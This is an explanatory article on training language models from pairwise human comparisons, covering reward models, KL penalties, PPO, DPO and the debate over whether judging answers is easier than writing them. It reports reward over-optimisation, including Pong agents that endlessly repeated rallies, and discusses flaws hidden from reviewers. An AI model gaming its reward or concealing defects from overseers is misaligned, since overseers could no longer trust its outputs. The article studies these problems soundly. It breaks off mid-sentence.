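# Training AI models on human comparisons instead of human-written answers

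## What is a pairwise preference judgement, and how does it differ from a written target?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, samples one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, most of it from the web. They call this stage pretraining and the resulting model a pretrained model, or base model.

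A base model continues text, which is not the same as answering a request. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows the difference by comparing how two models respond to the same prompt (the text a user supplies): "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama 3.1 model further, gave his name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. This tidier completion (the text a model writes in reply) comes from training after pretraining, and people can contribute to that training by writing answers or by choosing between them.

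In the more direct method, a person writes the completion that the model should have produced for a given prompt. That text is called a demonstration, or target output, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model further to reproduce such texts. This works much like pretraining on a small, carefully chosen body of text. At each position in the demonstration, training raises the probability of the token that the person wrote. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of models, includes a demonstration by one of its annotators (people paid or asked to supply examples or judgements). The prompt asks for a poem to help someone remember the first ten elements of the periodic table, with one line for each. The annotator had to know the elements in order, find something to say about each, and make the lines more or less rhyme.

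### What the annotator sees

A comparison requires much less of an annotator than a written answer does, because the annotator only has to read two responses and pick one. Lambert gives an example that anybody can try in *Lecture 8* of his course on these methods. Two commercial models received the prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish" in February 2025. Poem A uses neat couplets to describe a fish in a small bowl who vows to find new joys every day and, in the last line, has an ocean in her heart. Poem B rhymes more loosely and is built around a joke that a fish with three seconds of memory finds every lap of the bowl new.

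That choice is a pairwise preference: a judge's selection of the better of two completions to the same prompt. The training data then holds the prompt, the two poems and a mark against one of them. The annotator has written nothing, and need not be able to explain the choice or describe a poem better than either. ("Judge" covers models as well as people, since a model can make the same choice.)

Comparison forms differ in how much they ask for beyond a simple choice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of simulated robots and video games, rather than text. Each clip lasted a second or two, and people could prefer either one, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. Meta's annotators had to choose an answer, and then grade it as significantly better, better, slightly better,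 or "negligibly better/ unsure". The instructions in *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for research on these methods, also separate "better" from "slightly better", and annotators used the weaker option in about 18% of their choices. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues use a six-step scale from one answer being much better to the other being much better. Their form also has an option for cases where neither answer is valid and a space for a reason in one or two sentences, and three to five people judge each pair independently.

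Much of this detail is lost before training. *AlpacaFarm* treated a slight preference exactly like a strong one. Wang and colleagues removed any pair that even one annotator had marked as having no valid answer, and they did not train their scoring models on pairs whose averaged verdict was a tie. Meta kept some of the gradation by requiring a larger gap in score between two answers when the annotator had judged one much better than the other.

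Some datasets ask annotators to score each answer, for example out of ten, instead of comparing answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) found in early experiments that people struggled to make fine numerical distinctions consistently, and experiments on synthetic tasks indicated that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. The study's annotators picked the best of four completions rather than the better of two, so that the effort of reading each prompt went towards judging several answers.

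### A text to copy and a pair to rank

A demonstration specifies every word of the desired answer, while a pairwise comparison records only which completion an annotator preferred. An annotator who picks poem A over poem B may be choosing between two poor poems, and with a factual prompt both completions may be wrong. Lambert notes in the textbook that the chosen answer is often only the better of those shown. Unlike a demonstration, though, a comparison also provides a text for the model to move away from. Supervised fine-tuning uses only examples to imitate, one token at a time, whereas a comparison applies to whole completions and marks one of them as worse.

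A person traditionally writes the demonstration, while the completions in a comparison normally come from models, preferably the model being trained or a closely related one. The person making the comparison only ranks texts that already exist.

A model cannot copy an ordering, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the recorded choices to train a separate reward model, which gives any completion a single score. They then adjust the original model so that its completions score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the original model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. In both methods, the model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action (here, each possible completion) a probability.

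Even if the best available author writes every demonstration, supervised fine-tuning scores the model on how well it reproduces that author's texts. This measure penalizes a better poem to the extent that it differs from the author's. With comparisons, a judge who sees the better poem can pick it, even if the author could not have written it. The central claim made for the method is therefore that the best author's skill need not limit the model, because people only have to say which output they prefer.

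A judge need not be able to write the better answer, but the model has to produce it among the completions the judge sees, and the judge has to recognise it as better. Many tasks also require more of the judge than an opinion. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for judging scientific answers, experience as a software engineer for judging code, and fluency in the relevant language for judging non-English answers. People with these qualifications could presumably have written many of the answers themselves. It is safer to say that comparisons move the limit from what people can write to what they can tell apart, and how far that moves it is an empirical question.

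### From measuring opinions to training models

Paired comparison began as a way of measuring things that have no physical unit. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone argued that one could place the seriousness of different crimes, for example, on a numerical scale by repeatedly asking people which of two was worse. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model that most preference training now uses. In its present form, it assumes that the chance of A being preferred to B depends only on the difference between their scores. Christiano and colleagues liken it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the odds of a win. The early work turned choices into numbers that described the things compared or the people comparing them, but did not use those numbers to train anything.

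The step from measuring to training came in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Somebody has to specify the reward, and around 2011 several groups took up cases in which nobody could. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was motivated by swarms of robots. The desired behaviour belongs to the swarm as a whole, so an expert can neither write down a reward for a single robot nor show it what to do, and is "only able to judge and rank the behaviors demonstrated by the learning agent". (Here, the robot "demonstrates" a behaviour by acting.) In the method, which Akrour and co-workers first presented in 2011, the robot tries out a policy and the expert says whether the result beats the best one so far. The robot then revises its estimate of what the expert likes, picks a new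 policy and repeats the process. On two benchmark problems, including a model of cancer treatment, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy.

In the same paper, Akrour and colleagues make an early version of the point about ceilings by contrasting their approach with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's performance. That technique assumes the expert's performance is optimal and repeatedly adjusts the estimated value J so that J(agent) < J(expert) for every policy the agent has tried. An agent that outdid the expert would therefore still be given a lower value. Learning from preferences doesn't impose this inequality, because it doesn't use the expert's performance.

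Around the same time, Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues developed reinforcement learning from preferences rather than numerical rewards. Aaron Wilson and colleagues (2012) built a learner that presented pairs of short stretches of behaviour for comparison, and Christiano and colleagues followed this format closely five years later. In Wilson's experiments, however, the judgements came from a statistical model of a judge rather than from real people.

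Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work with ordinary people and large neural networks. Their first stated aim was to solve tasks in which a person can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. Their example is a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. People can see which of two attempts by the robot went better, even though they couldn't steer it through the manoeuvre themselves. Contractors with no special expertise took three to five seconds on average to judge each comparison.

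Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language models in 2019, using OpenAI's pretrained model GPT-2. They were interested in tasks where collections of human-written answers are missing or inadequate and where an automatic formula is a poor measure of what people want. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then applied it to the wide range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. OpenAI says it later trained ChatGPT with the same methods, with small differences in how it collected the data.

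### Needing no demonstrations and using none

Training a model on comparisons does not require demonstrations, but some of the main projects used them as well, while others did not.

| Project | Human targets for the task | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | None | Several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips per task |
| Ziegler and colleagues | None, though the models for the style tasks first trained on text from books | 5,000 choices for style and 60,000 for summaries, each the best of four |
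| Ouyang and colleagues | Demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts | Rankings for 33,000 prompts |
| *Llama 2* | 27,540 demonstrations | More than 1.4 million pairs |

The 2017 and 2019 work showed that people's choices can define a task without anyone supplying an example answer. But GPT-2 had already learned English from human writing on the web, so for a language model, "no targets" can only mean no targets for the specific task being trained.

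Since Ouyang and colleagues, the usual method has started with demonstrations. Their annotators wrote answers, and the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on them. Annotators then ranked completions, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train the fine-tuned model further. Lambert treats the first stage as a prerequisite, arguing that RLHF works well only from a strong starting point. A judge can rank only what the model produces, and a choice between two completions that both ignore the question would teach the model little about answering it. Most of the completions that Ouyang's annotators ranked came from models already fine-tuned on demonstrations, so the demonstrations affected the comparisons too. If such a model writes better than people do, the comparisons are not the only cause, and the natural check is to compare it with the same model after training on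 the demonstrations alone.

Meta, however, came to rely less on demonstrations. It stopped collecting them at 27,540, after its researchers checked 180 examples by hand and were surprised to find that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as those its annotators had written. Meta then shifted its effort to comparisons and ended up with about fifty for every demonstration. The sample was small and the researchers had built the model themselves, so this is better evidence of why Meta shifted its effort than of how good the model was.

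According to Lambert, models have since taken over most of the demonstration writing in the first stage as well, because stronger models produce better completions at scale than most human writers can, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Tülu 3, for example, began with supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, most of them written by models such as GPT-4o. Such a pipeline still trains on many written targets, but people wrote few of them. It is less clear whether models can replace people in making comparisons. Academic studies find that preferences from models work about as well as preferences from people, yet the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Wang and colleagues point to tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically, such as writing an engaging story, which depends on creativity, pace and plot.

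## How do choices between two answers change a model?

To turn recorded choices into new token probabilities, developers usually work in a loop. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe the loop for a model that summarises posts from the discussion site Reddit. The team, at OpenAI, first fine-tuned the model on summaries that the posts' own writers had supplied. The loop then has four steps:

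1. Sample summaries of each post and ask annotators to pick the better of two.
2. Train a reward model to predict the annotators' choices.
3. Adjust the policy by reinforcement learning so that its summaries score highly on the reward model.
4. Sample summaries from the adjusted policy, collect more choices and repeat.

The summaries compared in step 1 came from the current policy, the policy's starting point, other models and human writers. The real project was also less tidy than the list, because the team kept changing its procedures while it collected almost 65,000 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues had earlier run the steps at the same time. Their simulated robots kept practising while people judged clips of the practice and the reward model was repeatedly refitted to those judgements.

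### Turning choices into scores

Step 2 relies on the Bradley-Terry model. In its original form, each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Lambert shows how to get from there to the version that preference training uses, by letting the score r be the logarithm of the strength:

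P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each completion a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring completion a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The scores come from a neural network. Stiennon's team took the summariser that it had already fine-tuned and added a layer that outputs a single number in place of the next token. The network reads the post and one summary and returns r for that summary, then does the same for the other. Training lowers this loss, averaged over all the recorded choices:

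loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The reward model is trained with the cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of error for a model that predicts which of two things will happen. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. If the two summaries have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the chosen summary scores 1 higher, and rises to 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. Each training step therefore raises the score of the chosen summary relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the reward model had the order wrong.

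Suppose that 100 annotators compare the same two summaries and 73 prefer the first. The average loss is lowest when the first summary's score is about 1 higher than the second's, because that gap predicts a 73% win rate. If all 100 preferred the first, the loss would keep falling however large the gap became. In practice few pairs receive so many judgements, so the reward model has to learn patterns that hold across pairs. This also lets it score completions that nobody has judged. Lambert notes that developers usually train it on each comparison only once so that it does not overfit, or memorise the particular examples.

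Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula to allow for mistakes. In the original formula, the chance that a judge picks the worse clip approaches zero as the gap in scores grows, but real people make mistakes at a fairly constant rate. They therefore assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, so even a much worse clip has at least a 5% chance of being chosen. When a judge called two clips equally good, the loss counted half a win for each. The adjusted formula still assumes that one score per completion can account for everyone's choices, which is doubtful when judges have different tastes.

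The choices determine only the differences between scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 predict the same choices as scores of 102, 101 and 100. The amount added can vary from prompt to prompt, since annotators compare only completions to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two sets of scores equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. It proves that equivalent scores predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy in step 3. So a poem that scores 5 is not necessarily better than an answer about tax that scores 3, because no annotator compared them.

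Developers set the zero point of the scores by convention. Stiennon's team shifted its scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, and Christiano's team rescaled its scores to an average of zero and a constant spread. The human choices do determine the size of the gaps between scores, since doubling every score would raise a predicted 73% chance that a person picks the higher-scoring answer to 88%.

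### Turning scores into probabilities

Once every completion has a score, the simplest plan would be to train the policy to score as highly as possible. Taken literally, this would leave the policy writing a single completion to each prompt, and everything would depend on the reward model being right about that completion. The usual objective therefore includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training:

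objective = average score − β × KL(policy, reference model)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If p(y) is the policy's probability of a completion y and ref(y) is the reference model's, the divergence is the average of log(p(y) / ref(y)) over the completions that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

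Training subtracts the penalty from each completion's score. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to write a summary, its score drops by about 2.3β, because the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy trying varied summaries and to stop it from drifting to summaries unlike any that the reward model was trained on.

This objective has an exact solution. Lambert derives it in full, and the argument needs only a little algebra. Both parts of the objective are averages over the policy's completions, so the policy should maximise the average of

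r(y) − β log(p(y) / ref(y))

Dividing by β and reversing the sign turns this into the task of minimising the average of

log(p(y) / ref(y)) − r(y)/β

Because r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the two terms combine into the logarithm of p(y) divided by ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). The values of ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) are all positive, like probabilities, but they do not add up to 1. Let Z be their sum over every possible completion. Dividing by Z gives a proper set of probabilities:

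new(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between the policy and new(y), minus log Z. Z does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the policy equals new(y). So the best policy multiplies each old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs. The reference model is the prior (the probabilities before the evidence), the scores are the evidence, and the new policy combines them. On this reading, the penalty helps define the target the policy is meant to match, because without it the target would not include the prior.

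### A worked example

Suppose a model can write only three summaries of a post. Summary A is precise but rare, B is passable, and C, which the model usually writes, is vague. The reward model scores them 2, 1 and 0, which means it predicts that people would choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time.

| Summary | Reference probability | Score | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.5 |
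|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.35 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.60 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

With β = 1, the formula multiplies A's probability by exp(2), or about 7.39, and B's by exp(1), or about 2.72, and leaves C's unchanged. The results, 0.37, 0.95 and 0.60, add up to 1.92, and dividing each by that total gives the column for β = 1. Halving β doubles the exponents, so A's multiplier becomes exp(4), or about 55, and B's becomes about 7.39.

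At β = 0.5, A goes from the rarest answer to the most common, although nobody wrote it. The model already produced A one time in twenty, so the annotators only had to prefer it when it appeared. The formula can only reweight completions to which the reference model already gives some probability, so a good answer that starts out far rarer than A needs a much higher score, or a much smaller β, to become common.

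The example also shows how the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a single answer. A policy that always wrote A would have an average score of 2, but its divergence from the reference model would be log(1/0.05), or about 3, so with β = 1 the objective would be about −1. Leaving the model unchanged gives 0.45, and the probabilities in the table give 0.65, the highest possible value.

Nobody can fill in such a table for a real model, because Z is a sum over an infinite set of possible texts (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024, *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*). Developers know the form of the best policy but cannot calculate it, so they need a procedure that approaches it from a limited number of samples.

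### Proximal policy optimisation and best-of-n

The classic procedure is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement learning algorithm that was later applied to language models. The policy writes completions to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the KL penalty is subtracted from each score. Another network, the value function, estimates the final result from the text so far. PPO makes a completion's tokens more likely if the result is better than this estimate and less likely if it is worse. The difference between the result and the estimate is called the advantage.

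In the example, the reference model's average score is 0.45. When the policy first writes A, the score of 2 is far above that average, so A becomes more likely. B also becomes more likely, while C, which scores 0, becomes less likely. As A becomes more common, its penalty grows. At the probabilities in the β = 1 column, the score minus the penalty is 0.65 for all three summaries. None does better than expected, so the probabilities stop changing.

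The word "proximal" refers to keeping each update small. A batch of completions is reliable for training only the policy that generated it, but developers often take up to four training steps on one batch before sampling again. PPO therefore compares each token's current probability with its probability when it was sampled, and removes the incentive for further change once the ratio passes a fixed limit. If the limit is 20% and a successful token started at a probability of 0.10, PPO stops pushing it up at 0.12. This method, called clipping, limits how far the policy moves on one batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves over the whole of training.

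PPO needs several models at once. In Stiennon and colleagues' set-up, the reward model and the value function were each as large as the policy, and the reference model also had to stay available. The team gave the value function its own parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) because updates to a shared network could partly destroy the policy's abilities early in training. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical analysis of the method, describes the training as unstable and highly sensitive to its settings.

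Best-of-n is a much simpler way to use a reward model. The developer samples n completions to a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the language model's parameters. In the example, best-of-4 returns A if it appears at least once in four completions, which happens about 19% of the time. It returns B about 68% of the time and C about 13%. The developer would need to sample at least 14 completions to get A more than half the time.

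Rafailov and colleagues used best-of-n as a benchmark because its results depend on the quality of the reward model, not on how well the reinforcement learning went. In their dialogue experiment, the benefit levelled off at about 128 completions. The drawback is that the model must generate n completions each time a user wants one answer. Developers can avoid this by fine-tuning the model on the highest-scoring completions, which Lambert calls rejection sampling.

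### Training on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes from reading the solution backwards. The formula for new(y) starts with scores and gives the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to start with a policy and give the scores for which that policy would be best:

r(y) = β log(new(y) / ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is still impossible to calculate, but it is the same for every completion to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. When one score is subtracted from the other, the terms with Z cancel:

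P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β log(new(A) / ref(A)) − β log(new(B) / ref(B)))

Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can report for a given text. Developers can therefore put the policy they are training in the place of new(y) and use the reward-model loss from step 2 on it directly:

loss = −log sigmoid(β log(p(chosen) / ref(chosen)) − β log(p(rejected) / ref(rejected)))

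The scores in the example can be recovered from the probabilities. With β = 1, the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old is 1.35 for A, 0.35 for B and −0.65 for C. These are the original scores, each lowered by log Z, which is 0.65, so the gaps between them are still 1. A policy and its reference model therefore work together as a reward model.

Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and co-workers tried a version without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

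DPO uses no separate reward model, value function or sampling during training, so it resembles ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a saved file of pairs. Human judges preferred the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts to the PPO model's in 58% of comparisons, though the largest models in the study had only about 6 billion parameters. Lambert reports that DPO did slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several later comparisons, but that leading developers still use it widely because it is simple. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods give the same policy under idealised assumptions, although in practice reinforcement learning with a reward model and fresh samples often does better.

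DPO doesn't sample text from the policy during training, so it never scores the text the policy would currently generate. The loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected completions, and that gap can grow even while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. Lambert calls this preference displacement. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to texts outside the pairs, which no annotator has seen. It is unclear how much harm this does in practice.

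Like the basic reward-model loss, DPO ignores the strength of a preference. Amini and colleagues changed the DPO loss so that the chosen answer has to lead by a larger margin when the preference is stronger. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and looked for the runs that best balanced positive sentiment with closeness to the original model. All of the best runs used the margin when there were 5,000 training pairs, and about two-thirds did when there were 7,500. But an automatic sentiment classifier supplied both the choices and their strengths, so the strengths were much less noisy than an annotator's "slightly better" would be.

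### Why old comparisons stop being enough

A reward model learns from the completions that annotators saw, and training then changes which completions the policy writes. If 1,000 pairs were drawn at random from the reference model in the example, about 485 would contain the same summary twice and provide no information. About 420 would compare B with C, and only 95 would compare A with B or C, so the reward model would have the least evidence about A. After training with β = 0.5, A makes up 46% of what the policy writes, so any error in A's score affects nearly half of the output. Another 1,000 pairs drawn from the new policy would include about 500 that compare A with B or C.

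A real model can give far more than three answers, and most of those that become common during training will not have appeared in the first round of comparisons. The reward model guesses their scores from their resemblance to texts that annotators did judge. Training the policy towards high scores therefore also moves it towards answers whose scores are too high, a problem known as over-optimisation. *RLHF Deciphered* points out that the starting model's outputs mostly deserve low scores, so the reward model is trained on few good answers and is less reliable when scoring them. The remedy is to have people compare the new outputs and to retrain the reward model on their choices.

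Christiano and colleagues tested what happens without this remedy by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the reward model learned only part of what counts as playing well. Some of the resulting players avoided losing points but never tried to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Normally, the team asked for comparisons throughout training but gradually less often, so that the reward model would be reasonable from the start and still adapt as the player changed.

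Ziegler and colleagues made the same comparison with language models. For Reddit summaries, annotators preferred the model trained with fresh comparisons 71% of the time over one whose reward model had seen only the original model's outputs. The second model's summaries were often inaccurate. But the two approaches worked about equally well for continuing a text in a given style. The researchers suggest this may be because the style tasks needed very little data. Fresh comparisons also complicate the work, so it makes sense to check whether a task needs them.

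Human comparisons can be collected in batches rather than continuously. Stiennon and colleagues sent annotators large batches and retrained on everything collected so far, partly to better control the quality of the judgements. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic updated both the reward model and the policy about once a week in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Meta also collected its comparisons for *Llama 2* in weekly batches, and its reward models were still becoming more accurate as the data grew.

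Recent figures from chat models in public use show how quickly a reward model can become outdated. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), reward models predicted the choices in later, unseen batches with an accuracy of about 55–60% for comparisons that used static chats and 50–55% for those that used interactive ones. Random guessing would give 50%. Adding a new batch to the training data improved accuracy on that batch, with little loss on older ones. Between the September and December 2024 versions, accuracy over all the data rose from 65% to 75% for static chats and from 57% to 65% for interactive ones. The changing policy probably explains only part of the weak predictions, since users' requests can also change between batches.

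Groups that can't afford repeated rounds of human judgement can use a preference model instead. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained one on a varied collection of public datasets, then used it in place of annotators to judge new completions as the policy changed. The preference model's judgements are still based on the older human judgements in those datasets. If the policy starts to write something unlike anything in them, the preference model has to extrapolate, just as an outdated reward model would.

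## Can people judge answers they could not write?

Reward models and DPO both take the annotator's choice as evidence of which completion is better. For a model to write better than its annotators, they must still choose correctly between completions that are better than any they could write. In a short passage headed "Beyond Human Supervision", *Llama 2* argues that people can do this.

The researchers see two weaknesses in demonstrations. Annotators vary a great deal in how well they write, and a model fine-tuned on their texts learns the whole range, including the worst of it. The skill of the best writers also limits how well the model can perform. Annotators are "arguably" more consistent when they compare two answers than when they write one, so a reward model quickly learns to give bad answers low scores. As training goes on, the model may also write in ways that even the best annotators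 would not have thought of, but people can still judge which of two such answers is better. The researchers compare this to art, which many people can appreciate and criticise without being accomplished artists.

To support the point about bad answers, the researchers show a chart of successive versions of the chat model, in which the lowest-scoring answers gradually disappear. But the scores come from a reward model, so the chart mainly shows that training raised the score it was designed to raise. The researchers offer less evidence for the point about exceeding the best writers. They "posit" that RLHF is the fundamental reason language models surpass human annotators at certain tasks, and they cite two outside studies of models doing so. They did not run an experiment that separates the effect of comparisons from the effects of pretraining and demonstrations, or check whether annotators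 choose correctly between answers better than their own. The comparison with art doesn't settle this, because someone who enjoys paintings may still be unable to say which of two competent portraits is better, or to notice that one is a forgery.

### Is checking an answer easier than producing it?

The generation-verification gap is the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one. Models may have a similar gap, if a reward model can learn to recognise good answers more easily than a policy can learn to write them. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 study of simulated robots, argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is generally easier than generation. He was then working at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He hoped that AI systems could do much of this research while people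 evaluated it, which would save effort only if evaluating the research is easier than doing it.

The theory of computation has precise examples of problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the result. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Sudoku puzzles, Wei's example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, also take much longer to solve than to check. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no quick method for solving them, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

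Leike also gives less formal examples. Spectators can see who is winning a football match without being able to play at that level. Shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Employers have to evaluate work in less time than their staff spend doing it, and if these evaluations were worthless, companies that skipped them should outperform those that did not.

Leike estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). In an experiment in which separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Leike considers this very high, given that writing took about a hundred times as much effort as reviewing. But if each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still have agreed about 63%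 of the time (0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625). Two committees can also agree because they share a mistake. Leike limits his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), John Wentworth, who also works on alignment, objects that the analogy with NP is close to circular. NP is by definition a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is not surprising that checking is the easier part. His counterexample from outside NP is the task of writing a computer program that halts, or eventually stops running. This is trivial, since a program that prints a single word will do, but no general method can determine whether any given program halts.

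A reply to Wentworth gives a simpler case that uses the same mathematics as Cook's example. Anyone can multiply two primes together, but someone who receives only the result would have to factor it to confirm that it is the product of two primes, which is extremely hard for a large number. If the person who made the number also hands over the primes, checking is quick. The difficulty of checking therefore depends on whether the answer comes with evidence. Another reply points out that a judge could demand a proof that a program halts, and reject any program whose proof was too hard to follow.

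Leike also acknowledges exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a signature is yours. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but very hard to tell whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. He leaves open whether code is easier to check than to write when the reviewer cannot risk running it, since rewriting the program from scratch might take less work than finding a flaw hidden in the original.

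### Finding a flaw and ruling flaws out

The two sides are partly discussing different claims. If someone says that a program has a flaw in line 40, a competent reader can check that line. But the claim that the program has no flaws covers every line and every possible input, so no single example can establish it.

Whether software is easier to check than to build depends on what is being checked. Wei observes that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build but very little time to check that it works properly. This holds for checking that photographs load and messages arrive, but Wentworth argues that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure. According to a reply to Wentworth, this is because an attacker can put all their effort into hiding one weakness, while a defender has to look everywhere. The same reply notes that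 a correct report of a particular weakness is still quite easy to verify.

Leike's principle therefore holds best where an answer's quality is visible or its writer can supply evidence for it. It also helps if the judge can miss some problems without serious harm. Wentworth's objection applies where an answer is good only if it has no hidden defects, and it is most serious where the writer has a reason to hide them. He argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing an error were punishable by death, he says, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The reply was that nobody would then feel competent to write papers either, and that a meaningful chance of catching bad work is enough to make delegation safe. Wentworth returned to the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. His best guess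 is that Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 robot study, thinks checking solutions is generally easy, which would make delegation generally workable.

They also disagree about how often people miss important flaws. Wentworth points out that people would mostly fail to notice these flaws, so knowing of few examples is weak evidence that they are rare. In reply, a commenter suggests looking for flaws that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise. The commenter had looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly easily once someone had pointed them out. But an annotator comparing two answers normally has to find the flaws alone. Researchers have also tried giving judges help.

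An annotator can compare two answers without confirming that either is free of flaws. One commenter gives the example of a customer who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile is 6.0000001 inches tall, confirming its height would take very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, an annotator who cannot follow one of two answers can prefer the one that is easier to check. This doesn't help when both are equally hard to check.

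### How much time judging saves

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise novels. The same pool of annotators wrote summaries of some passages and chose between model-written summaries of others. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes. Writing a summary took another 4 minutes, while comparing summaries took another 1.5. Including reading time, a comparison took 4 minutes and a written summary 6.5, so comparing took about 40% less time.

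Annotators saved even more time when they read a passage once and made three comparisons between three summaries of it. Each comparison then took 1.8 minutes on average, less than a third of the time needed for a demonstration. The team also briefly had annotators write several summaries of the same passage, but each person's summaries were too similar to be worth collecting.

Judging summaries of whole novels takes almost as long as writing them, because the judge must first read the book. Annotators took over 12 hours on average to read a novel and a little over an hour more to write the summary, so even a judge who chose instantly after reading would save only about one hour in 13. To avoid this reading time, Wu and colleagues had the model summarise short passages and then summarise the summaries, so that people could judge the later stages without having read the book.

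*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides the best figures for professional work. It tests how well AI models do tasks from 44 occupations. The experts who supplied the 220 publicly released tasks reported that the work took them 404 minutes on average. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, or about 27% as long, according to OpenAI's monitoring software. The two times are not strictly comparable, because the experts estimated their own working times (other professionals checked the estimates) and the reviewers were other experts from the same occupations.

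Spending a quarter of the working time on review can cancel out the benefit of using a model. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who tries a model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. If w is the share of comparisons in which experts preferred the model's work to a human expert's, then

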